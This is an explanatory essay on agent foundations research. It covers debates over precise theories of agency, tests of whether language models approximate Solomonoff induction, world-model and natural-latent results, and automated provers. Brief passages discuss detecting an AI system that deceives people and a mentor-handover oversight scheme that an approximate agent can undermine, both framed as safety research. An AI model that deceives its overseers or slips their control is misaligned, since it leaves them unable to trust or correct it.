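To conclude that no mechanical procedure can do it, one must also accept that Turing's machines capture the informal idea of a procedure. Nobody can prove this, because the informal idea has no exact statement. The best evidence is that several definitions with quite different starting points, including Church's, Turing's and one Emil Post gave independently in 1936, define the same functions.

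This history supports part of what defenders of agent foundations claim, namely that a good question may lack a precise statement, that finding one may be most of the work, and that a mathematician may be able to do this without experiments. It also supports Altair's remark that researchers need some experience of their subject, since Turing knew what it was like to calculate by following rules.

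But Turing had help that MIRI often lacked. Logicians could already have recognized a positive solution to Hilbert's problem, and they had solved special cases. They also agreed on many examples, such as long division, against which they could check a proposed definition of "procedure". Work on logical uncertainty had similar help from a list of properties that people had wanted for decades. Work on logical counterfactuals has few undisputed examples for a definition to fit. Researchers agree that the agent should take ten dollars rather than five, but philosophers still argue about Newcomb's problem. Independent proposals have not converged either, since causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend different actions.

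The anonymous commenter's other objection is that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Many intuitive ideas have no such theory, and choosing computation as the precedent assumes that agency is another exception. The commenter added that people need experience to know where computability theory matters in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes $10^{30}n$ steps on an input of length $n$ is efficient by the usual theoretical standard but far too slow to use.

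### String theory

Nate Showell, another commenter on Altair's essay, compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Drawing on physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticisms of string theory, he argued that both fields have chosen subjects that protect them from experiment. String theorists study the very early universe and the Planck scale, where energies are about a million billion times those in the largest particle collider. Agent foundations researchers, in his view, study idealised superintelligent systems. He argued that theorists in both fields use things that do exist mostly as targets to fit their models to. In string theory these are known particles, and in agent foundations they are humans and present AI systems. He thought early computer science was different because its theorists could expect to run experiments eventually.

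Altair called this a misconception. He wants a general theory of agency that will make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that he had been describing the field's method, not its aim, and that string theorists also want to understand ordinary particles but try to do so by reasoning about extreme energies. He asked to see a testable prediction. Altair replied that most researchers in the field don't use reasoning about idealised superintelligence as their main method. Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on joint AIXI, gave an example of a prediction: he had expected language models to do reasonably well at a task related to Solomonoff induction without special training, and they apparently did, though he called the connection very loose.

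The comparison damages string theory less than Showell suggests, so it is less useful to critics. As the commenter Mitchell Porter explained, many versions of string theory contain particles and forces like those we observe, though usually with others that nobody has seen. To succeed, a version must also give the right masses and strengths of interaction, which are hard to calculate, though physicists are getting better at it. String theorists therefore have a demanding test that requires no new experiments, because physicists have already measured these numbers. Agent foundations has no comparable set of numbers. Aaronson even held up string theorists as an example to follow.

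Physicists cannot reach the Planck scale with any foreseeable machine, but agent foundations researchers can already observe people and AI systems that pursue goals, which makes Showell's complaint harder to dismiss. The anonymous commenter asked whether Altair's theory would imply anything about either, and if not, why anyone should trust it for the first very powerful systems, which will probably be messy too. They thought researchers do lack some data, since nobody knows how far the systems that matter behave like agents. If a theory of agency applies to every kind of agent, as Altair hopes, at least some of its consequences should be observable in the agents that already exist.

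### Whether rationality has a precise theory

Both sides choose the comparisons that fit their expectations about agency. Ngo made those expectations explicit in 2018 when he described "realism about rationality", the view that intelligence is more like momentum than biological fitness. He wrote that people who hold this view find it natural to believe that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that any body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He doubted all this mainly because human minds and neural networks are messy. He was optimistic about mathematics in general, but less so about a mathematics of intelligent thought.

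One reader, Villiam, replied with a story about two groups who want to know how the planets move. One insists that the orbits must be circles, and the other that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors will find the answer, whereas the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo answered that planets happen to be easy to describe with mathematics. If the same groups were investigating what makes people happy or start-ups succeed, the second would make progress by trial and error while the first wrote ever more elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

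Demski replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, but he didn't think this counted against MIRI's work. The theory of evolution explains why organisms are alike in so many ways without a formula for fitness, and he would be glad to have something similar for agents. Kosoy objected to the example itself and argued that biologists do study fitness mathematically. In Kosoy's view, the details of one animal are complicated only because it is one arbitrary case out of very many, and a general theory can be much simpler than any of its instances.

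A commenter called cousin_it doubted that good methods of reasoning would be simple. The schoolbook method of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. Faster methods take about $n^{2.8}$ and $n^{2.4}$ steps, but each is more complicated than the one before. Kosoy replied that either some understandable method is about as fast as possible, or the methods keep getting faster and more complicated without end, and in the second case she would expect mathematicians to be able to prove that too. She expects a theory of intelligence to resemble complexity theory, which seldom determines which algorithm a programmer should write but does show what kinds of guarantee are possible.

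Ngo's reply to Demski made his doubt easier to assess. Scientists learned how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that electricity was a flow of electrons. Ngo thought researchers might likewise discover what intelligence is by studying how it works in actual systems, whereas MIRI mostly studied what happens as intelligence increases without limit. He doubted that a biologist could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children, since "perfect fitness" may not make sense. Demski answered that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality and was trying to break it down, as in logical induction, which is about reasoners with limited computing power. Demski was right about the purpose of logical induction, though its theorems still describe what happens in the limit.

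Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more concerned with whether a theory would be useful than with whether it exists. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates without thinking about the gates, because the description of a gate is almost perfectly accurate. Rough theories don't support such towers. If each level's description is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, five levels all hold only 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. *Something like realism about rationality* divides Shah's argument into three premises:

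- It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels above it.
- Real systems with general intelligence are at least two levels above theories of embedded agency.
- Those theories will always be imprecise.

The page suggests that Demski would reject the last premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would probably reject the first. If so, MIRI's researchers disagreed about what their work would eventually produce. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Aaronson, also questioned the first premise. He noted that people have used rough theories of management and of liberal government to build companies and states that work fairly well, though he granted that these are not as reliable as safety might require.

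Ngo has since largely changed his mind. In a comment on Altair's essay, he wrote that he now basically endorsed something very close to the position he had criticised, though he would have to reread his old essay to say how close. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more as they treat physics. He also holds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence about economies and societies can improve technical work on alignment. His change of mind shows that a well-informed sceptic can come to expect a precise theory, but he did not point to a theorem that had persuaded him, and his new view is not itself such a theory.

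An analogy is more useful as evidence if it implies something researchers can check. If agency resembles computation, people with different starting points should arrive at equivalent definitions. There are a few signs of this. Reflective oracles came out of a question about embedded agents and turned out to solve a problem game theorists had posed, and one criterion for logical induction implied ten properties people had proposed separately. There is no such agreement in decision theory. The record gives some reason to expect neat theories for parts of the subject, but much less for agency as a whole.

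### Which arguments need a finished theory

Some defences of the research depend more than others on whether a precise theory exists. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for highly reliable agent design. They call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on it, and imprecise if they can build at most one.

| Argument | What the research has to produce | Does it need a finished, precise theory? |
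|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Better understanding of some topics that matter for safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Researchers who are much less confused about minds and agents | No |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do | Yes, and it must cover every agent |

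Wei Dai has made the incidental argument for decision theory, which he thinks could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. This is the easiest argument to defend because it doesn't depend on the research being better than any alternative. The other three arguments imply that no one can align smarter-than-human AI without the research.

To separate the last two, let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfactory degree, how the AI system $x$ will act. Precise specification requires a theory for which

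$$\exists x\, P(x),$$

so one well-understood system would be enough. Prediction requires

$$\forall x\, P(x),$$

which includes systems that somebody else has built by methods nobody understands. Demski expects that people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who made the prediction argument, though Dewey and other critics seem to have had it in mind. Wentworth does make it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things that they could never calculate particle by particle.

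Critics have different objections to each argument. Wei Dai himself worries that the research might speed up the development of powerful AI, which he has given as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. Some critics of the deconfusion argument say that machine learning research also makes people less confused, and Shah thinks that an imprecise theory would be too many steps away from real systems to help. Two of the arguments need a precise theory. Shah and Christiano doubt that one exists, and Dewey doubts that it would help even if it did.

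The historical comparisons support these arguments unequally. The history of infinity supports the argument for deconfusion, since mathematicians benefited from better concepts long before anyone had a final theory of sets. The theory of computation is a precedent for exact theory, but it supports the prediction argument less well. Turing's definition covers every program, and his first important result from it was that no general method can predict even whether an arbitrary program will stop. A theory that covered every agent could therefore offer only rough or partial predictions, as Wentworth's comparison with statistical mechanics allows.

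## Tests on existing AI systems and the use of automated provers

Wyeth's prediction to Nate Showell was about Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to predict, which mixes the forecasts of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. He expected language models to do fairly well at the same task *in context*, which means learning a sequence's pattern from the sequence itself, without further training. Solomonoff induction is older than MIRI, and most of the people who have compared it with language models work on machine learning or information theory. But MIRI's agenda started from AIXI's shortcomings, and his prediction is one of the few claims connected with the theory that anyone can check on existing systems.

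### Why a language model might resemble Solomonoff induction

Language models train by predicting the next piece of text. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually came next. Suppose each training sequence comes from some environment $\nu$, and that $\nu$ turns up with probability $w_\nu$. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from the known result that the predictor with the lowest average loss is then the mixture

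$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu.$$

A model that is trained well enough therefore predicts like a Bayesian who starts with the probabilities $w_\nu$ and updates them while reading. If $w_\nu$ is roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, this Bayesian is Solomonoff's predictor.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, aimed for Solomonoff's weights by training networks on the output of random programs. Their results show that suitable training data can push a network towards the ideal. But ordinary language models train on text that people wrote, and the argument gives no reason to expect the sources of that text to have Solomonoff's weights.

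*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) disputes this, pointing out that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that its computable substitute for the prior is already close to the real one, which is much of what needed proving. Wan and Mei also used their theory to develop a method for choosing the worked examples in a prompt. They pick examples where the model has little confidence in the correct answer, and they report that this helps. This is weak evidence for the theory, because one could recommend teaching a model from its mistakes without relying on Solomonoff's work.

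### Two tests with different verdicts

Wyeth spent a week testing whether models trained only on text could predict the output of random programs. He generated 10,000 binary sequences with such programs and measured how well several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicted the next bit. He compared them with statistical models that predict from the last few bits, and with a network he trained on sequences of this kind for about a tenth as long as Google DeepMind had trained its version.

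The specially trained network did best, but not by much. Every size of GPT-2 easily beat the statistical models, though larger versions did not consistently beat smaller ones. Wyeth had set out to refute the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, and he later cited the result as a successful prediction, though he called it surprising in his write-up. He also said it was unclear whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work. One reader pointed out that even a model that guessed patterns at random until one fit would make somewhat similar predictions, as long as it could express a wide enough range of patterns.

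Zenil and colleagues used a stricter standard. Suppose a mixture $M$ includes some simple code $C$ with weight 0.10. Then $M$ gives every sequence $x$ at least a tenth of the probability that $C$ gives it, so

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 C(x) + \log_2 10 ,$$

and $M$ can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind $C$, however long the sequence. For $C$ they took the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. They then had 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict digits in sequences from a fixed class of 177,591 programs.

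None of the 26 stayed within the bound. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128. Over 256 symbols, the three closest to the bound settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. Zenil and colleagues found no evidence that larger models or extra training brought the predictions closer to a mixture of programs.

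This was a better test than Wyeth's in one respect, because a theorem about mixtures supplied the bound. But the weight of 0.10 was a choice, and a mixture that gave the simple code a weight between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-13}$ could also end up 7 to 13 bits behind and then fall no further behind. The three best models may therefore still behave like such mixtures. The other models' results are harder to explain this way, though some of the 26 were versions with heavily compressed parameters, which may have hurt their scores. Zenil and colleagues also argue for a rival approach, in which a system builds and tests explicit programs or equations.

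The two tests reached different verdicts partly because they measured different things. Wyeth compared average losses on the output of random programs, and Zenil and colleagues asked whether a model's disadvantage against a simple code stops growing. Li and Teng show how much the choice of measure can matter. Let $\eta$ be the amount, in bits, by which a predictor's average loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. In an environment of weight $w$, the mixture's total squared error is at most about $\log(1/w)$, but the approximate predictor's can be as large as about

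$$\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}.$$

For example, suppose the mixture gives some opening of a sequence a probability of one in a million. A predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it replaces the next 10,000 forecasts with 50/50 guesses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss rises by at most $10{,}000 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$ bits. But in an environment that always produces this opening, and where a simple rule determines every later symbol, the predictor does no better than chance 10,000 times in a row. The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments according to their weights.

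A model can therefore score well on average and still predict terribly in rare environments, but Solomonoff's method is attractive largely because its guarantee covers every computable environment. The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction is not precise until someone says how to measure the approximation, and these researchers had not agreed on a measure before running their tests.

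### Training on random computations

Bloem (2025) tried to apply the idea in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*. A monkey typing at random would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but it would do so sooner if its typing were run as computer code, because it would only have to type a program that prints them. Random data that has passed through a computation has more structure than pure noise, and some of that structure may also occur in real data.

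Bloem fed random characters into neural networks with random weights, and fed some of the output into further random networks. He trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long. Before training them on any real data, he tested how well they predicted characters from Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and the Linux source code.

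A predictor that treats all 256 possible characters as equally likely needs 8 bits per character. Bloem's models needed fewer on every dataset. On the real data, they also beat a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five preceding ones using statistics from the same passage, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But they failed to beat the Markov model on most of the artificial test sets. One of these sets repeatedly gives six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need only half a bit per character on this set, but Bloem's models did not solve it.

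He then trained one of the models further on Wikipedia and on Linux code. It reached about the same performance as a fresh network after roughly a million fewer sequences, not counting the 20 million artificial sequences it had already seen. The first stage therefore reduces total training only if the model can be reused for many later tasks.

The theory predicted that training of this kind should help, because a mixture predicts almost as well as any source it includes. But it gave no estimate of the benefit and doesn't explain why the models would improve on Wikipedia but fail to reverse six bits. Bloem admits that "universal" is a slight overstatement, since his method doesn't sample from a universal distribution and a truly universal model would do these artificial tasks easily. He also tried the explicit universal machine that Grau-Moya and colleagues had used as a source of training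 data. He suggests that his random networks outperformed it because they run faster on graphics chips or happen to suit natural language, but neither explanation comes from the theory of Solomonoff induction.

Bloem aimed to save training data, and his paper isn't about agents. Wyeth mentioned the experiment as apparent support for his view of language models, but said he had not looked into it yet.

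### When the predictor also has to plan

An agent that plans with an approximate predictor has an additional problem, because it tends to choose actions whose results the predictor overrates. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to such agents. The paper lists "agent foundations" among its keywords and builds on the theory of AIXI, so it belongs to the field itself.

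In one of its examples, an agent makes twenty choices between 0 and 1, and then may win a prize. Every sequence of choices wins half the time, except twenty zeros, which wins a quarter of the time. The agent's model is right about all the other sequences but gives twenty zeros a three-quarters chance of winning. If the agent chose at random during training, it would have tried twenty zeros only about once in a million attempts, so the mistake would add less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But an agent that plans with this model will choose twenty zeros every time and win half as often as it could have.

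Suwandi also considers Golden Handcuffs, a proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen in which an agent hands control to a mentor when it expects to do badly. A version with an approximate predictor might hand over control at exactly the same moments as the ideal version and still act differently the rest of the time. In Suwandi's simplest case, there are two possible worlds, which reward opposite actions, and neither version hands over control. The ideal agent regards the two actions as equally good and happens to pick the right one, while an arbitrarily small error leads the approximate agent to pick the wrong one.

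These theorems describe what would go wrong under stated conditions, but Suwandi writes that none of them explains the behaviour of a trained network. He suggests building small artificial worlds in which researchers could calculate every probability exactly and measure how close trained predictors come to the worst case. Researchers could run this test, which came out of agent foundations, on existing systems, but Suwandi doesn't report having done so.

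### The world-model theorem

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, written about a year after he started work in 2022, Altair suggested that any process able to succeed in a wide range of worlds would have to build a model of the world it is in. "How can we prove this?" he asked. He didn't say what would count as a model or a wide range of worlds.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, contains a theorem close to what he wanted, but about a wide range of goals rather than a wide range of worlds. By the theorem, any agent that can achieve enough of these goals must have learned a model of its environment. The model must be in the agent's internal activations, because these determine what it does.

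A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and an agent can bet that 100 pulls will open the door either more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. An agent that chooses well will pick "more than $k$" when $k$ is well below 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is well above it. By varying $k$ and watching for the switch, an observer can estimate the 0.7 from the agent's choices alone. If an agent does well on enough such goals, about enough features of its environment, an observer can recover a model of all those features in the same way.

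Machine learning researchers outside MIRI's programme proved the theorem, though its question and method would fit well within it. The theorem is conditional, which makes it hard to test. If researchers searched an AI system and found no world model, they could conclude that the system was not general enough or that they had searched badly. Some of the evidence is also older than the theorem. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed a representation of the board. Richens and colleagues offer a reason to expect findings like this, but they did not predict this one.

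*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as a reason to develop a language model that simulates the environments in which AI agents work. Few of MIRI's own theorems have been cited as a reason for an engineering project. But the project does not test the theorem, and the theorem doesn't strictly support the project, because training a world model separately may not help even if every general agent already contains one.

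### Natural latents

Wentworth's work with David Lorell on *natural latents* is agent foundations proper. They want to know when two agents with different concepts can nevertheless translate between them. A "latent" is a hidden variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes. According to *Natural Latents* (2025), the conditions that guarantee translation are, for a latent $\Lambda$ and two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$:

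- once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry no further information about each other;
- $\Lambda$ can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two batches of a thousand tosses of the same bent coin. Either batch is enough to estimate the coin's bias, usually to within about three percentage points, and once you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. The bias is an approximate natural latent, so two observers who saw different batches should both arrive at the concept.

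Exact natural latents are much rarer. One exists only if some fact can be determined from either observation alone and accounts for all of the dependence between the two. Two bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. They are dependent, but because every combination of values is possible, no informative fact can be determined with certainty both from the first bit alone and from the second alone. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

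These conditions let anyone check whether a natural latent exists for a given probability distribution. Predictions about AI systems also require assuming that a trained network will represent and use these variables. One reader who is usually critical of agent foundations thought the evidence already favoured Wentworth, citing an experiment in which different models had similar internal representations even on unfamiliar data. Another reader replied that the experiment had been published as a table of correlations with no account of the method. Networks with similar designs and training data might also resemble one another for other reasons, so a proper test would have to measure how closely their representations satisfy the two conditions.

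The second reader also doubted the assumption itself. For more than 99% of human history, nobody had an exact concept of temperature or entropy, although these are about as natural as concepts get. An intelligent system might likewise function without the concepts the theory identifies.

### What critics still find missing

None of these tests concerns logical inductors, reflective oracles or the theory of trust between successors. The quantitative experiments are about an ideal predictor that MIRI took from earlier work, and people outside agent foundations ran most of them. So the critics' complaint that the field lacks tests still applies to its best-known results.

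The reader who doubted natural latents also made the complaint more generally. This reader wrote that theories of agency seem unaffected by the fact that current AI systems are language models with some reinforcement learning, and that for every mathematical model that captures a real system, a great many similar ones don't. A defender replied that some theory has to come first. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system is deceiving people can't just look for activity connected with deception, because the system may be thinking about someone else's deceit. The researcher needs to know what deception by the system itself would look like. That is a good reason to want definitions, but it doesn't show that agent foundations has found the right ones.

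Altair replies that his theory is not yet developed enough to support strong claims. In his agenda he wrote that running experiments at that point "would not be an honest activity", because he would be doing it only to look scientific. He thinks theories of agents could eventually make predictions, and in the meantime he checks his definitions against a list of examples that includes a ball rolling downhill, biological evolution, humans and AI systems. A definition of optimisation that didn't distinguish a rolling ball from an evolving species would be doubtful, unless there were a reason to treat them alike.

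He also set himself a rough timetable, expecting to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of the sixth. One reader asked what his feedback loops were and worried about how anyone would recognise real progress. The list of examples partly answers this because it can expose a bad definition, but Altair decides whether a definition handles an example well. One of his open questions is how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an optimiser. Once he has a definition, researchers could apply it to existing systems, which would give outsiders more to check.

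### Handing the problems to automated provers

Mathematics can check ideas without experiments, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving research-level theorems. They could in principle work on any precisely stated problem in agent foundations. One candidate is Christiano's conjecture about neural networks. Another is whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that prevent it from learning. A third is the technical condition in the theory of Self-AIXI that nobody has proved for any class of policies.

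Provers could also check old work. A *proof assistant* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. The claimed proof that Garrabrant's topological space does not exist uses set theory that few people in the field can follow, but the rest could trust a version that a proof assistant had accepted. A similar check of the 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem might have shown years before 2025 that it missed a class of strategies.

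In March 2026 someone asked on a forum, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether anyone was trying this. The questioner thought AI systems might search for insights as well as proofs, and assumed somebody was already working on it, despite a common view that such research would be too slow if advanced AI arrives soon. The most detailed answer, apparently from Wentworth, described his experience with Lorell, who gives problems to language models about once a day. The models work best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combine several such facts to complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. They had also greatly sped up the pair's coding. But for anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

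The pair were still testing two newer models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked whether these were any different. They said that both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to judge them on new theory. No one in the discussion reported that an AI system had settled an open problem in agent foundations. This is one team's experience, and other researchers may be using provers without writing about it. In related work, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post written under Ngo's mentorship about games between a person's present and future selves, says that AI helped substantially with the mathematics.

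Wentworth and Lorell's experience fits the distinction between problems that have a definite statement and problems that don't. A model can finish a dense proof with a known goal, and a person can check it. But Wentworth and Lorell spend much of their time looking for the right definitions, and no proof assistant can certify that a definition is the right one. Before a prover could search for a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, someone would have to define "satisfactory" formally, which researchers have been unable to do since 2014.

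A prover could still shorten the search. Given a proposed definition of counterfactuals, it could look for a simple decision problem in which an agent using that definition provably takes five dollars when it could have taken ten. Researchers found this flaw in proof-based agents by hand, using Löb's theorem. If a prover could find such flaws within hours, researchers could discard bad definitions much faster. They would still have to propose the definitions and agree on the right answer in cases less obvious than a choice between five and ten dollars.
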